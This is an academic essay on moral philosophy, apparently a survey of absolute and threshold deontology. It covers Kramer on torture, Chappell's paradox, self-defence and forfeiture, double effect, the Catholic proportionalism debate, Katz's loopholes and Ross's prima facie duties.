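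Kramer thinks the act is wrong mainly because of what Melvin makes of himself: he becomes the thugs' instrument and treats his wife, Miranda, in a way that nobody should ever treat another person. He breaches a duty to himself and another to her. But he also has a more stringent duty to protect her from something worse, so Kramer concludes that Melvin chose correctly and still did wrong. Melvin owes Miranda fairly mild amends, and a court should acquit him. If she had begged him to refuse, torturing her would not even have been the best of his bad options.

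Kramer's account has a drawback for an absolutist who wants a rule to settle what people do. It preserves the judgment that torture is always wrong, but it also implies that Melvin should torture Miranda, partly because she would suffer so much if he refused. A weakly absolute ban on murder could likewise be compatible with telling someone in the hostage case to commit the murder and make amends afterwards, which would resemble the advice of threshold deontology. Anscombe wanted to exclude the murder itself, even if the murderer was remorseful.

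Any absolute ban on torture also needs a definition of torture. McMahan points out that twisting someone's arm should not count, so absolutists have to set the required level of pain fairly high. They must then explain why causing pain just above that level can never be justified when causing slightly less pain sometimes can. Kramer can soften this contrast because he thinks wrongs vary in gravity, but he still needs a line between what is always wrong and what may not be wrong at all.

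### The paradox of deontology

A consistent code can still seem irrational. If murder is so terrible, why not commit one to prevent five? *Illustrating the Paradox of Deontology (2016)* separates this puzzle from the question of how bad murder is. Even a consequentialist who thinks one murder is worse than five deaths from other causes would commit one to prevent five murders.

Samuel Scheffler, who gave the paradox its best-known form, argued that it arises from an ordinary idea of rationality: if one option is certain to achieve your goal better than another, it is rational to choose the better one, other things being equal. Deontologists seem to want murders not to happen, yet they tell us to act in ways that lead to more of them.

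Kramer thinks Scheffler confuses preferring no murders to some with preferring one murder to five. Deontologists have the first preference, but it does not follow that they must always have the second, or think it permissible to bring about one murder instead of five. Someone who kills one person to prevent five murders does not achieve a world without murder, and she ensures that she has committed one herself. Kramer adds that we try to maximize many things in everyday life, but normally within moral limits.

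This removes the contradiction, but an absolutist still has to explain why the means of preventing murders matter so much. Nearly everyone cares whether one person is murdered or five, and Kramer himself thinks it desirable to reduce the number by permissible means.

The traditional answer is that the reason not to murder is agent-relative, because each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this as keeping one's own moral house in order, and notes that this focus on oneself can look unattractive. The absolutist can seem to let five people die to avoid doing wrong herself. Nagel replied that it makes no sense to speak of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity for a good cause, because if the act were justified, doing it would preserve one's integrity. His reply is fair, but it assumes we already know whether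 the act is justified.

A special responsibility for my own acts also does not fully explain the constraint. Suppose I have planted a bomb that will kill five people tomorrow, and I can stop it only by killing someone else today. If my aim is to commit as few murders as possible, I should kill that person. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* rejects this conclusion and proposes that constraints refer to a time as well as to a person. On this view, my reason is to avoid killing anyone now, and tomorrow's explosion does not change it.

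Steuwer's *Constraints, you, and your victims* (2023) appeals instead to the relation between a person and those she would harm. This may avoid the charge of self-absorption, since the reason not to kill would concern the victim as well as the killer's record.

Others explain the constraint without referring to the agent. Frances Kamm argues that a constraint against killing expresses the high status of every person. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five killings, anyone could be treated that way, including the five. More people are killed when the constraint is respected in such a case, but everyone keeps the status of someone whom others may not use like this. Kagan objected that people would gain a different kind of status if we were allowed to do whatever was needed to save them. Kamm's defenders therefore have to explain why being safe from such treatment matters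 more than being entitled to rescue.

### Chappell's new paradox

In *Preference and Prevention* (2022), the consequentialist philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell tries to derive a contradiction from what deontologists should want other people to do. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) sets out the steps. Five murderers are each about to kill a different person. A sixth man, called Protagonist, may be able to stop them by killing someone else. There are four possible outcomes.

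| Outcome | What Protagonist does | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills one person, which stops the five murders | 1 |
| Failed Prevention | Kills one person, but the five murders go ahead | 6 |
| Six Killings | Kills one person for fun while the others kill five | 6 |

Imagine a bystander with no personal stake in any of this. Let *D* measure how strongly she should want an outcome not to happen, with one ordinary extra murder adding 1. Chappell's argument then runs as follows:

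1. *D*(Six Killings) = *D*(Five Killings) + 1, because the only difference is one more ordinary murder.
2. *D*(One Killing to Prevent Five) > *D*(Five Killings). Protagonist acts wrongly if he kills the one, and a bystander should want him not to act wrongly.
3. *D*(Failed Prevention) > *D*(One Killing to Prevent Five) + 1. Once Protagonist has killed his victim, it matters enormously whether five more people die.
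4. *D*(Failed Prevention) ≤ *D*(Six Killings). The same people die, and trying to save lives is no worse a motive than killing for fun.

Steps 2 and 3 imply that Failed Prevention is more than one murder worse than Five Killings. By step 1, it must then be worse than Six Killings, which contradicts step 4. Chappell concludes that the moral difference between five killings and six is too small to fit the deontologists' constraint. To keep the constraint, they would have to say that it hardly matters whether the rescue succeeds, which would fail to take the five murders seriously.

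Kieran Setiya, who defends step 2, argues that when the five can be saved only by wrongly killing someone, "the damage has been done," and that killing the one makes a bad situation worse. Chappell objects that the five are still alive, and that it matters a good deal whether they stay alive.

Many deontologists would reject step 2. They can say that Protagonist must not kill the one, while a bystander may hope that he does. In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), Chappell ridicules this with a bystander at Footbridge who shouts "Push!" and, when invited to do it himself, answers that pushing would be wrong. A reader commented that such a bystander need not be disappointed in the person who refuses to push, and that in a case with five murderers he could be dismayed at the murderers instead. Chappell accepted that deontologists could make this reply, but was unsure whether it removed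 the awkwardness.

In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore finds it deeply implausible that we should all give priority to minimizing violations committed to prevent other violations. He adds that, other things being equal, each of us should prefer someone else breaking a promise to breaking one ourselves. That is a reason to keep constraints agent-relative, but it doesn't settle what a bystander should hope for.

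Chappell calls the view that rejects step 2 "quiet" deontology. *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote* reports that almost every deontologist who commented on the paper ended up accepting this view, with Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon as exceptions. One journal rejected the paper as uninteresting because its reviewers thought the quiet view was obviously what deontologists believed. Chappell argues that the view has an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose a robot will push the heavy man off the footbridge if most onlookers vote for it. Quiet deontologists may not want to vote for the push, but they hope it happens, so they should abstain and let a consequentialist decide.

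The quiet view still forbids a person to push, so it does not turn into consequentialism about what she may do. But it leaves her with the same hopes as a consequentialist about what everyone else does. Anscombe was not quiet in this sense. In 1956 she publicly opposed Oxford's plan to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, because he had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a wrong she did not consider his business alone.

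An absolutist like Anscombe has to resist the argument elsewhere. She might deny that a bystander's hopes fit into a single ranking. While Protagonist is deciding, the bystander should hope that he refrains. If he kills the one anyway, the bystander should hope that the five survive. Neither hope is strange, and they contradict each other only when Chappell puts both on one scale. A commenter on *A New Paradox of Deontology (2020)*, an early version of Chappell's argument, made the related point that more traditional deontologists can treat how tragic a situation is and how wrongly someone acted as separate questions, with no single answer to which situation is worse.

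Chappell can ask the same question about the past. Suppose the bystander learns that either Five Killings or One Killing to Prevent Five happened yesterday, but not which. Everyone involved has already chosen. Hoping that only one person died means hoping that Protagonist committed a murder, while hoping that he refrained means hoping that five people were murdered instead of one.

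## Permitted killing: self-defence, side effects and the test of proportion

Even strict absolutists usually allow some killing. Anscombe's rule protects the innocent, so it does not forbid killing an attacker, and a rule against intentional killing does not cover every death that someone causes as a side effect. A critic will ask why the rules stop there. If attackers lose their protection only because killing them does more good than harm, then the exception depends on weighing results after all. Defenders answer that each exception has its own justification, which does not depend on that weighing.

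### Self-defence and forfeiture

Suppose a man is about to murder someone whose success he envies, and the victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) uses this case to show that the permission to kill in self-defence does not come from saving more lives, since one person dies whatever the victim does. The usual explanation is that the attacker has forfeited his right not to be killed, so the victim does not wrong him by throwing the grenade. Philosophers call such an attacker *liable* to be killed.

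The workman on the side track in Trolley has not forfeited his right not to be killed. People who would turn the trolley towards him think saving five lives outweighs that right. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification. Because he keeps the right, many think he or his family should receive compensation, and some think he may fight back. The envious murderer can't claim compensation, and he certainly may not fight back with a grenade of his own.

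Forfeiture applies to each attacker separately, so it can permit a defender to kill more people than he saves. If five people set out to murder an innocent man, and he can stop them only by killing all five, most people think he may kill them. But most people think he may not kill one innocent bystander to save himself, or even to save himself and a friend.

A consequentialist could reply that a murderer's life has only a fraction, *w*, of the value of an innocent person's. Killing *n* attackers to save one victim then does more good than harm only if *n* × *w* is less than 1. If *w* is a tenth, the victim may kill nine attackers but not eleven. If *w* is zero, there is no limit, but then it would not matter if the victim killed an attacker he could have stopped by locking a door. And if *w* is anything below 1, a surgeon may kill a murderer for his organs to save a patient the murderer never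 threatened.

On the usual view of forfeiture, both of those killings are wrong, because an attacker loses only his right against the force needed to stop his attack. The consequentialist could match these verdicts by letting *w* depend on whom the attacker threatens and on whether anything milder would stop him, but his formula would then just restate the theory of forfeiture.

The theory has unsolved problems too. Suppose Evelyn and Fred have each hired a hit man to kill Wayne, and both hit men arrive at once. Wayne can survive only by using Fred as a shield against Evelyn's man and Evelyn as a shield against Fred's. Most people think he may do this, although each would die to block a threat that the other caused. So attackers seem to forfeit protection against slightly more harm than is needed to stop their own attack, and nobody has found a good way to say how much more.

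Some philosophers also doubt that one person may kill any number of attackers, especially attackers who are only partly to blame. Tomlin, who published a book on proportionality in 2025, thinks the badness of so many deaths can eventually outweigh the victim's justification. Kamm disagrees, arguing that if killing each attacker is proportionate on its own, killing all of them is too. If Tomlin is right, consequences do limit how many attackers a victim may kill, but the limit is well above the one attacker that a simple count of lives would allow.

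Results also affect how much force a defender may use. As Ellis remarked, nobody may kill to protect a gouty foot. If a woman can escape a murderer by breaking his arm, she may not kill him instead. But she may kill him if breaking his arm has only a one-in-ten chance of working and killing him has a nine-in-ten chance. She compares results only because the man has already forfeited some of his protection. If she used a grenade that would also injure a bystander, she would need a much greater benefit to justify the bystander's injuries than to justify her attacker's.

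### When the attacker has done nothing wrong

Forfeiture is most plausible when the attacker is to blame. Nozick imagined a victim trapped at the bottom of a well while the wind blows an innocent woman down on top of him. She will crush him and survive unless he vaporizes her with a ray gun. Many people think he may do so, but she has done nothing that could make her forfeit a right.

Two other cases lie between the falling woman and the envious murderer. In one, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car and will kill a pedestrian unless the pedestrian blows up the car with the driver in it. In the other, a homeowner aims a shotgun at a harmless man on her doorstep, mistaking him for his identical twin, a murderer who has just escaped from prison. Philosophers disagree about who is liable in these cases because they disagree about what makes a person liable.

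| What makes someone liable | Murderer | Homeowner | Driver | Falling woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being to blame for the threat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Treating someone as if he lacked a right he has (Quong) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Being morally responsible for the threat (McMahan, Otsuka) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Being about to violate a right, however innocently (Thomson) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

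McMahan thinks the driver is responsible because she knew that driving was risky and chose to do it. On his view, since somebody has to die, it is fairer for the driver to die than the pedestrian, because the driver took the risk. But McMahan does not say the same of a man who makes a phone call without knowing that a terrorist has rigged his phone to set off a bomb. The caller also took a risk, though a much smaller one, and it is not obvious why that difference should make it permissible to kill the driver but not the caller.

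Thomson's account is the only one in the table on which the falling woman is liable. The woman has no right to kill the man in the well, so Thomson thinks she will violate his right if she lands on him, even though she can't help it. Critics object that a falling stone has no right to kill anyone either, yet it violates no one's rights. Thomson can answer that only moral agents have duties. She has more trouble with a person who innocently blocks the only way out of a fire. Thomson thinks it would be wrong to kill him, but if innocence does not protect the falling woman, it is hard to see why it should protect him.

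Jonathan Quong relies partly on consequences to judge the case of the driver. He argues that the benefits of letting people drive carefully shape what rights we have, so we have no right that others refrain from careful driving. The driver therefore keeps her right not to be killed. Quong still thinks the pedestrian may kill her, because people may give their own lives extra weight. For the same reason, the driver may defend herself too. This permission needs some limit, because otherwise a starving man could use it to justify eating a baby.

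Steinhoff (2015) takes an intermediate position in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*. He argues that innocent attackers lose only their right against necessary self-defence, while culpable attackers also lose certain rights against unnecessary force.

In all these cases one person dies whatever the victim does, so the number of deaths cannot explain why philosophers disagree. They disagree about responsibility, fairness and the weight people may give to their own survival. An absolutist who finds none of the explanations convincing can also reject the exception. Michael Otsuka rejects it in the case of the falling woman, arguing that she is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander, so the man in the well may not kill her, even to save his life.

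### Exceptions as part of the rule

Saying that an attacker has forfeited a right implies that he once had it. Some philosophers prefer to say that nobody ever had a right not to be killed while trying to murder someone. This is an example of *specification*, the view that a rule's exceptions are part of its content and do not override it.

Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, defends specification with a case of Joel Feinberg's. A hiker lost in a blizzard finds your empty cabin, breaks in, eats your food and burns your furniture to keep warm. It seems that you have an exclusive right to use the cabin, that others therefore have a duty to stay out without your permission, and that breaking this duty is wrong. But the hiker also seems to do nothing wrong. Shafer-Landau resolves the contradiction by denying that your right is exclusive. You have a right to the cabin, but it never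 covered emergencies like this one. Rights can then be absolute, because anything that seems to override a right is really an exception within it.

Henry Richardson proposed in 1990 that people can often resolve a conflict between moral norms by making one of them more specific. A doctor torn between respecting a patient's wishes and protecting his life might conclude that the first duty concerns the wishes of patients who can think clearly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, Richardson discusses an assumption of Sidgwick's that would rule this method out. Sidgwick thought that only a third principle, more general and better supported, can rationally settle a conflict between two principles. Mill gave this role to the principle of utility.

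Richardson rejects the assumption. Following John Rawls, he thinks people can adjust general principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit together, without measuring everything on one scale. This answers critics who think only comparing results can show which exceptions to make. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, discusses the method as a way to keep an ethical theory's foundations firmly connected to its applications. But the connection is of little use if people can specify a rule to say whatever they like.

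Thomson objected that defenders of specification would have to decide which killings are permitted before they could say what exceptions the right to life has. In her example, which Montague discusses in *Defending Defensive Targeted Killings*, Aggressor drives a tank at Victim across open country, and Victim has an anti-tank gun. A defender of specification can say that Victim may fire because Aggressor's right to life has an exception for people doing what he is doing. Thomson asks how anyone could know that the right has this exception. If we added it only after deciding that Victim may fire, it cannot explain why he may.

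Shafer-Landau replies that we can start with a few general exceptions and apply them to cases we have not yet judged. A hard case may make us redraft an exception, but everyone who works with moral principles has to do that. But he concedes that deciding what a right contains is "the very same problem" as deciding when other considerations outweigh it. Specification describes the structure of rights but does not determine which exceptions they have.

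This concession limits how much specification can help an absolutist. A consequentialist could specify the right to life as a right not to be killed except when killing does the most good, so the absolutist still needs a reason for her exceptions that does not depend on the total good. One option is to say that only other people's rights can limit a right. Victim's rights would then limit Aggressor's right to life, so that it would not protect his attack. The five patients in Transplant would not limit the young man's right to life, because they have no right to his organs. The hiker's case is harder to explain this way, unless people who are freezing have a right to shelter.

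Another of Montague's cases tests Thomson's account, on which a person loses his right to life if killing him is necessary to stop him from violating someone else's. Aggressor's tank needs fuel, and Accessory, who also wants Victim dead, is bringing it in her truck. Victim will survive only if somebody destroys the truck with Accessory inside. Accessory is not about to kill anyone herself, so Thomson's account does not seem to cover her. Montague thinks a better account has to include how her actions and Aggressor's combine, and he explains joint action by the aims and beliefs that people share.

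Rewriting the exception this way has implications for other cases, so it does more than produce the desired verdict in this one. A driver who delivered the fuel without knowing what it was for would not share Aggressor's aim, so she would keep her protection even if killing her would save Victim just as surely.

### The four conditions of double effect

Aquinas justified self-defence by the defender's intention. He wrote that one act can have two effects, only one of which is intended, so someone who fights off an attacker may intend to save his own life without intending to kill. He added that using more force than necessary makes the act wrong. Augustine, eight centuries earlier, had not accepted killing in private self-defence at all.

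As an account of self-defence, this is strained. A person who throws a grenade at his attacker seems to be harming the attacker as a means of stopping him. Forfeiture explains the permission better. But double effect also applies to people who have forfeited nothing, which is where later writers have mostly used it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes Joseph Mangan's version from 1949, which permits an act with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

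1. The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

Allan's essay on Rational Realm mentions two cases that meet all four conditions. In one, a dike is about to burst and destroy a town. A man breaches it to save the town, knowing that two people will drown. Opening a dike is not wrong in itself. The man does not want anyone to drown, and the drownings do not help save the town, which would be just as safe if the two people got away. Saving a whole town is also a serious enough reason to accept two deaths.

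In the other case, people locked in a room find a time bomb. They throw it out of the only window, although they can see that it will kill a man below who has no time to escape. His death does not help them, and they would be glad if the street were empty. The fourth condition is easy to meet if there are ten people in the room, but probably not if there is only one, because he would save one life and end another.

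Now suppose the window is barred, and the ten can survive only by pushing an eleventh man on top of the bomb to absorb the blast. One person still dies and ten still live, but the plan fails the third condition because they need his body to save themselves. It would fail even if it saved more people. Khatchadourian notes in *Is the Principle of Double Effect Morally Acceptable?* that the principle is incompatible with utilitarianism and other pure forms of consequentialism, and this pair of cases shows why.

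Allan thinks the second and third conditions are mistaken. He imagines two doctors in a country that permits voluntary euthanasia. Each has a patient in constant pain who has repeatedly asked to die, and each gives the smallest dose that will stop the pain, knowing that it will kill. One doctor intends only to relieve the pain, and the other intends the patient's death as a lasting relief from it. Under double effect, only the second doctor acts wrongly, but Allan sees no moral difference between them.

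His example is an unfair test of double effect, because the doctrine is about harms. If death benefits these patients, as Allan's humanitarian argument suggests, neither doctor needs the doctrine to justify what they do. The man in the street below the bomb would be a better test, since nobody can say that he is better off dead.

It may also be unclear which effects a person intends. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Suppose someone steers a trolley into a workman to save a rare wildflower. We may be tempted to say that he intended the workman's death, though we would not say this of someone who did the same to save five people. If our moral verdict shapes how we describe the intention, the intention cannot justify the verdict. This problem resembles Thomson's objection to specification, and it is most serious where the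 facts allow more than one description. It is less serious in the barred room, where nobody could plausibly describe the eleventh man's part in the plan as an accident.

The fourth condition looks the most like consequentialism, since people usually understand it as comparing the size of the harm with that of the benefit. Critics such as Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre object that the condition is too vague to justify anything by itself. Whether a risky operation is justified, for example, also depends on whether the patient agreed to it, which is not a quantity of good or harm.

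Other writers have added to what the condition requires. Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must accept extra risk or give up some advantage to reduce the harm they do to civilians. Peter Cataldo reports that the Catholic tradition also considers how far the bad effect depends on the act, how certain it is, and how strong the duty is to prevent it. A person who takes all this into account is still weighing considerations, but total results are only one of them.

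### The Catholic dispute over proportionate reasons

Some Catholic theologians came to think that the fourth condition was the most important. The dispute began in 1965 with an article on double effect by Peter Knauer, a German Jesuit. Knauer argued that a person who causes harm intends it, in the sense that matters morally, if and only if they lack a proportionate reason for causing it. On this reading, the rule against intending harm no longer limits what a proportionate reason can justify, because we need to know whether the reason is proportionate before we can apply the rule.

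Knauer asked whether an act would defeat its own purpose in the long run, as when a student works without sleep until he is too ill to learn, and not simply whether it would do more good than harm. The theologians who became known as proportionalists, including Louis Janssens in Belgium and Josef Fuchs and Bruno Schüller in Germany, developed the idea. They called harms such as death and pain "premoral" evils. Besides the exceptions for killing that Connery discussed, they could point to surgery, where the Church already accepted that the benefit to a patient justifies cutting into him.

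The American Jesuit Richard McCormick gave three conditions for a proportionate reason. The good at stake must be at least as important as the good sacrificed, there must be no less harmful way to protect it, and the means of protecting it must not undermine it in the long run. McCormick applied these conditions to a version of Foot's riot case and still condemned the execution of the innocent man. He argued that the rioters are free to stop without the execution, and that giving in to them would deny that freedom and so damage something that the protection of life depends on.

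McCormick reaches the same verdict as the absolutist, but his reason supports an absolute ban less easily. If the damage to freedom is one harm among others, preventing a big enough riot should outweigh it. To rule that out, he would have to say that saving any number of lives could not compensate for the damage, and then the limit would no longer come from weighing harms.

The proportionalists' main opponents, the philosophers Germain Grisez and John Finnis, held that life, knowledge, friendship and a few other basic goods are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be compared on a common scale. If so, nobody can work out which choice would produce the most good overall, and it makes no sense to justify an attack on one basic good by its benefits to another. Edward Vacek replied that we compare values all the time, since otherwise we could not say that human beings are worth more than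 stones.

Vacek's reply shows that some comparisons are possible, but not that we can add up lives, friendships and freedoms in a difficult case. Grisez and Finnis accept double effect, so they still need some way to decide when a side effect is acceptable. They rely partly on fairness. A commander, for instance, should ask whether he would accept the same risk if the civilians were his own people. The number of deaths still matters, but he does not have to calculate which option has the best overall outcome.

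Bernard Hoose, who defended proportionalism in a 1987 book, thought the priorities in the traditional rules were wrong. Suppose your wounded friend is hiding in your house, and several enemy soldiers ask you whether he is there. Traditional teaching forbids you to lie, but if you tell the truth and the soldiers attack him, it allows you to kill them all in his defence. Hoose says a small lie might have prevented all the deaths. Grisez defends the ban by arguing that lying divides a person's inner and outer selves and damages real community. Hoose replies that violence does the same, and that the soldiers have already attacked the community. This is a strong objection to the ban on lying, but it also shows how little the traditional exceptions depend on results.

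Pope John Paul II rejected proportionalism in his 1993 encyclical *Veritatis Splendor*. He taught that some acts, including genocide, slavery and torture, are intrinsically evil, so choosing them is wrong whatever the person's further intentions or the circumstances. He also doubted that anyone could calculate all the good and bad effects of an act.

Many theologians thought the Pope had misunderstood proportionalism, and a book of replies, *The Splendor of Accuracy*, appeared the following year. Proportionalists say that a norm with an exception was never absolute, not that a good reason allows people to break an absolute norm. This correction is fair, but the disagreement remains because the Pope believed that some norms have no such exceptions. The argument has continued. The theologian James Keenan took a 2019 collection on intrinsic evil, edited by Nenad Polgar and Joseph Selling, to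 suggest that the concept was no longer useful.

### Permitted routes to forbidden results

If a result is wrong by one route and permissible by another, people have a reason to look for the permissible route. The legal scholar Leo Katz calls this "avoision", a mixture of avoidance and evasion. The Boston Fed's *The Good, the Bad, and the Legally Permissible* (1999) retells an example from his book *Ill-Gotten Gains*. A rich shoemaker wants a tax deduction for giving his son $1,000 a year, but the law does not allow one. His lawyer suggests that he give the son $10,000 and later borrow it back. He can then pay the son $1,000 a year in deductible interest.

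The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology describes how someone might do the same with a moral rule. If the rule forbids only intended harm, he can look for another purpose that the same act would serve and treat the harm as a side effect. For example, the man at the trolley switch might hate the workman on the side track and welcome an excuse to kill him. A rule against intended harm forbids him to turn the trolley for that reason, so he may try to persuade himself that he is doing it to save the five. A rule against using people's bodies does not forbid it, because turning the trolley would save the five even if the workman were not there.

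Anscombe thought that Catholics had often abused double effect in this way. First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* reports that she considered the principle crucial but blamed "double-think" about it for Catholics' lack of concern over killing the innocent in war. She argued in *War and Murder* that an intention is not a private mental act that we can produce whenever we like, and that we cannot choose a means without intending it. On this view, people cannot excuse a killing they chose as a means by saying they did not intend it, though they can still be mistaken or dishonest about why they acted.

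Katz does not believe that better rules would solve the problem. He argues in *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) that most loopholes have nothing to do with laws being too broad or too narrow. He compares them to voting, where Kenneth Arrow's theorem implies that someone who controls the agenda can sometimes manipulate the outcome under any reasonable rule, however well drafted. In *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind It* (2023), Katz and Alvaro Sandroni prove that all reasonable legal systems are open to extreme manipulation by people who neither lie nor break the law, and show that rules against evasion can have only limited success.

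Katz thinks the same is true of any morality that is not purely consequentialist. Someone who judges each act by its results has no reason to seek a different route to the same result. An absolutist can reply that taking the permitted route is not always a trick. If diverting a threat differs morally from killing someone for his organs, a person who chooses only to divert threats is respecting that difference.

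The reply is less convincing when people create the situation that makes the permitted route available. *Loopholes in moralities* (Pogge 1992) considers a morality on which you would be wrong to carry out a harmful policy yourself, but a dedicated agent could do it for you without wrongdoing. This gives people an incentive to hire agents. Pogge also mentions moralities that demand less economic justice across national borders than within them, so that a government can benefit by drawing new borders around the poor. His example is the "homelands" of apartheid South Africa.

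Self-defence is open to similar abuse. Suppose Enemy wants to punch Rival, so he insults Rival's mother, waits for Rival to attack and then hits him in self-defence. Kimberly Ferzan argues that Enemy has lost his right to defend himself against the response he predicted. Lisa Hecht objects that this is too harsh on the provoker, because if Enemy had foreseen a deadly response to his insult, he could not defend his life, whereas someone who started the fight with a punch could. Even if Ferzan's rule is too strict, she shows that an exception can include its own protection against abuse. Enemy loses his defence because he deliberately provoked the attack, even if his punch did less harm than the one he avoided.

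Jonas Haeg (2025) considers a victim who destroys his own Taser so that he can stop his attacker only by shooting him dead. Haeg thinks the victim may still shoot an attacker who is to blame, but that having destroyed the Taser makes it harder to justify shooting an innocent one.

### Proportion inside a limit

Suppose a code forbids killing an innocent person as a means, and allows an innocent death as a side effect only when the act saves at least five people. The table compares this code with a rule that requires people to save as many lives as possible.

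| Act | Save the most lives | Proportion inside a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one as a means to save a hundred | Required | Forbidden |
| Kill one as a side effect of saving four | Required | Forbidden |
| Kill one as a side effect of saving five | Required | Permitted |

Both rules involve counting, but they use the count differently. In the first row, the code's limit decides the case before any counting. In the second, the act would save three more lives than it takes, but that is not enough to outweigh the victim's right. In the third, passing the test of proportion makes the act permissible, while a maximizing rule also makes it a duty.

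Helen Frowe argues that a bystander who can turn the trolley at no risk to herself must do so. We normally have a duty to rescue people when we can do it at little risk or burden to ourselves and without imposing disproportionate harm on anyone else. Turning the trolley, if justified, meets both conditions. If she is right, the code and the maximizing rule give the same verdict in the third row. They would also give the same verdict in the second if the code allowed a death for any net saving of lives. Neither change would affect the first row, where a hundred people still die.

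A test of proportion can also exclude some benefits. In one of Jonathan Parry's cases, a murderer is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people inside. A rescuer can stop him with a grenade, but it will also kill an innocent bystander. Suppose that saving five would justify this side effect and saving four would not. If four of the five competently refuse to be rescued, Parry thinks the rescuer may not count the benefit to them, so she may not throw the grenade. A rule that maximized the number of lives saved would count all five. One worry is that Parry's view lets the four prevent the rescue of the fifth, who wants to live.

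The difference from maximizing depends mainly on where the limit comes from. If we follow Knauer and use proportion to decide which harms a person intends, we have to do the weighing before we can apply the limit, so the limit no longer restricts what the weighing can justify. Warren Quinn keeps the distinction between using people and harming them as a side effect, but does not make it absolute. On his version of double effect, harming someone by deliberately involving them in a plan requires a larger benefit than causing the same harm as a side effect. Quinn's principle would still forbid the surgeon to cut up one patient to save five, but it leaves open whether the surgeon could do it to save a million.

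## Prohibitions that give way to catastrophe

Threshold deontologists agree that the surgeon in Transplant may not operate, but would let him operate if enough lives depended on it. They have to explain how many lives are enough, and why counting lives in a catastrophe does not commit them to counting lives everywhere else.

### Moore's threshold

Much of the modern discussion goes back to a dispute about torture. In 1987 the Landau Commission, an official Israeli inquiry, reported on how the country's General Security Service interrogated terrorism suspects. It found the service's past methods largely defensible, morally and legally. The American legal philosopher Michael Moore examined that finding in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), where he called himself a "threshold deontologist".

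Larry Alexander, a legal philosopher who rejects threshold deontology, notes in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that the view permits breaking a constraint especially to avert something horrible, rather than just to make people quite well off.

Moore set his threshold very high. He thought that almost no decision facing a real interrogator would reach it, and that below it his view would ban torturing the innocent as strictly as absolutism does. In practice, he and Anscombe would rarely disagree about torturing an innocent person.

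Other philosophers had already considered such exceptions. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick left open whether rights still bind us in a moral catastrophe. He later said that he had not imagined the change as smooth, and compared it to the sudden jumps described by catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics. Nagel suggested, as an example, that killing an innocent person might be permissible to prevent the deaths of fifty.

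A single threshold for every constraint would have odd results. If it were a thousand lives, you could not lie to save 999 people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology therefore distinguishes a fixed threshold from a sliding one, which rises with the seriousness of the wrong. Samantha Brennan observes, for example, that much less has to be at stake to justify punching someone in the nose than killing him. Most people who accept thresholds probably have the sliding kind in mind.

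Permissions can have thresholds too. Most deontologists think that you may pursue your own projects instead of always doing the most good. For example, you may spend the afternoon writing your novel when you could have been raising money for a hospital. But if a city will burn unless you stop writing, you must stop. Moore and Brennan have both defended such limits.

### Ross's prima facie duties

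Threshold deontology can look like a new name for W. D. Ross's older theory. Ross, an Oxford philosopher, argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that we have several *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises, not harming people and helping those in need. Each duty counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed, so a person ought to act on whichever duty is weightiest in the circumstances.

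If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and come across an injured cyclist on the way, Ross would say you should stop and help. Breaking the promise doesn't require a catastrophe, because the duty to help competes with it from the start. Under threshold deontology, by contrast, the good that someone could do by breaking a constraint makes no difference to what she should do until it reaches the threshold. In *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology*, Horacio Spector distinguishes "balance deontology" from threshold deontology for cases where rights or principles conflict, although he treats both as matters of degree.

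The contrast is less sharp for a serious wrong. Ross thought we should keep a promise that would produce 1,000 units of good even if breaking it would produce 1,001, and that it would take a much greater difference to release us. If we give the duty not to kill enough weight, his theory will also forbid killing one person to save two but permit it to save some much larger number.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross's approach is unstable. If good results can override a prima facie duty, the theory risks collapsing into consequentialism. If only other duties can override it, the theory returns to specification, in which the rules contain their own exceptions. The risk of collapse seems exaggerated, at least for verdicts about what to do. In the example of the 1,001 units, the promise outweighs the better results, although a consequentialist who counts only those units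 would have to break the promise.

A prima facie duty may also leave you with an obligation after a stronger duty overrides it. On one reading, prima facie duties only help us find our real duty, and have no force once we have found it. On another, if you miss lunch with a friend because of a stronger duty, you still owe your friend an apology. Threshold deontologists can likewise say that a person who justifiably kills someone to save a city might still owe something to the victim's family.

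### Catastrophe without a threshold

Some philosophers are reluctant to say that killing an innocent person ever becomes right, but they also can't accept that we should let a city burn. Bernard Williams thought that some situations are so horrible that they lie beyond morality and even beyond reason, and that in them we just act. He expected that we would do what we had to, which might include torturing an innocent person to prevent a nuclear holocaust.

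The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that a morality would be a poor one if it failed us whenever things got difficult. Williams's position also makes it hard to explain how people can act better or worse in a catastrophe. If a general could save the city by killing one prisoner but kills three to save time, he has done something terrible to the other two, and we can give a moral reason for saying so.

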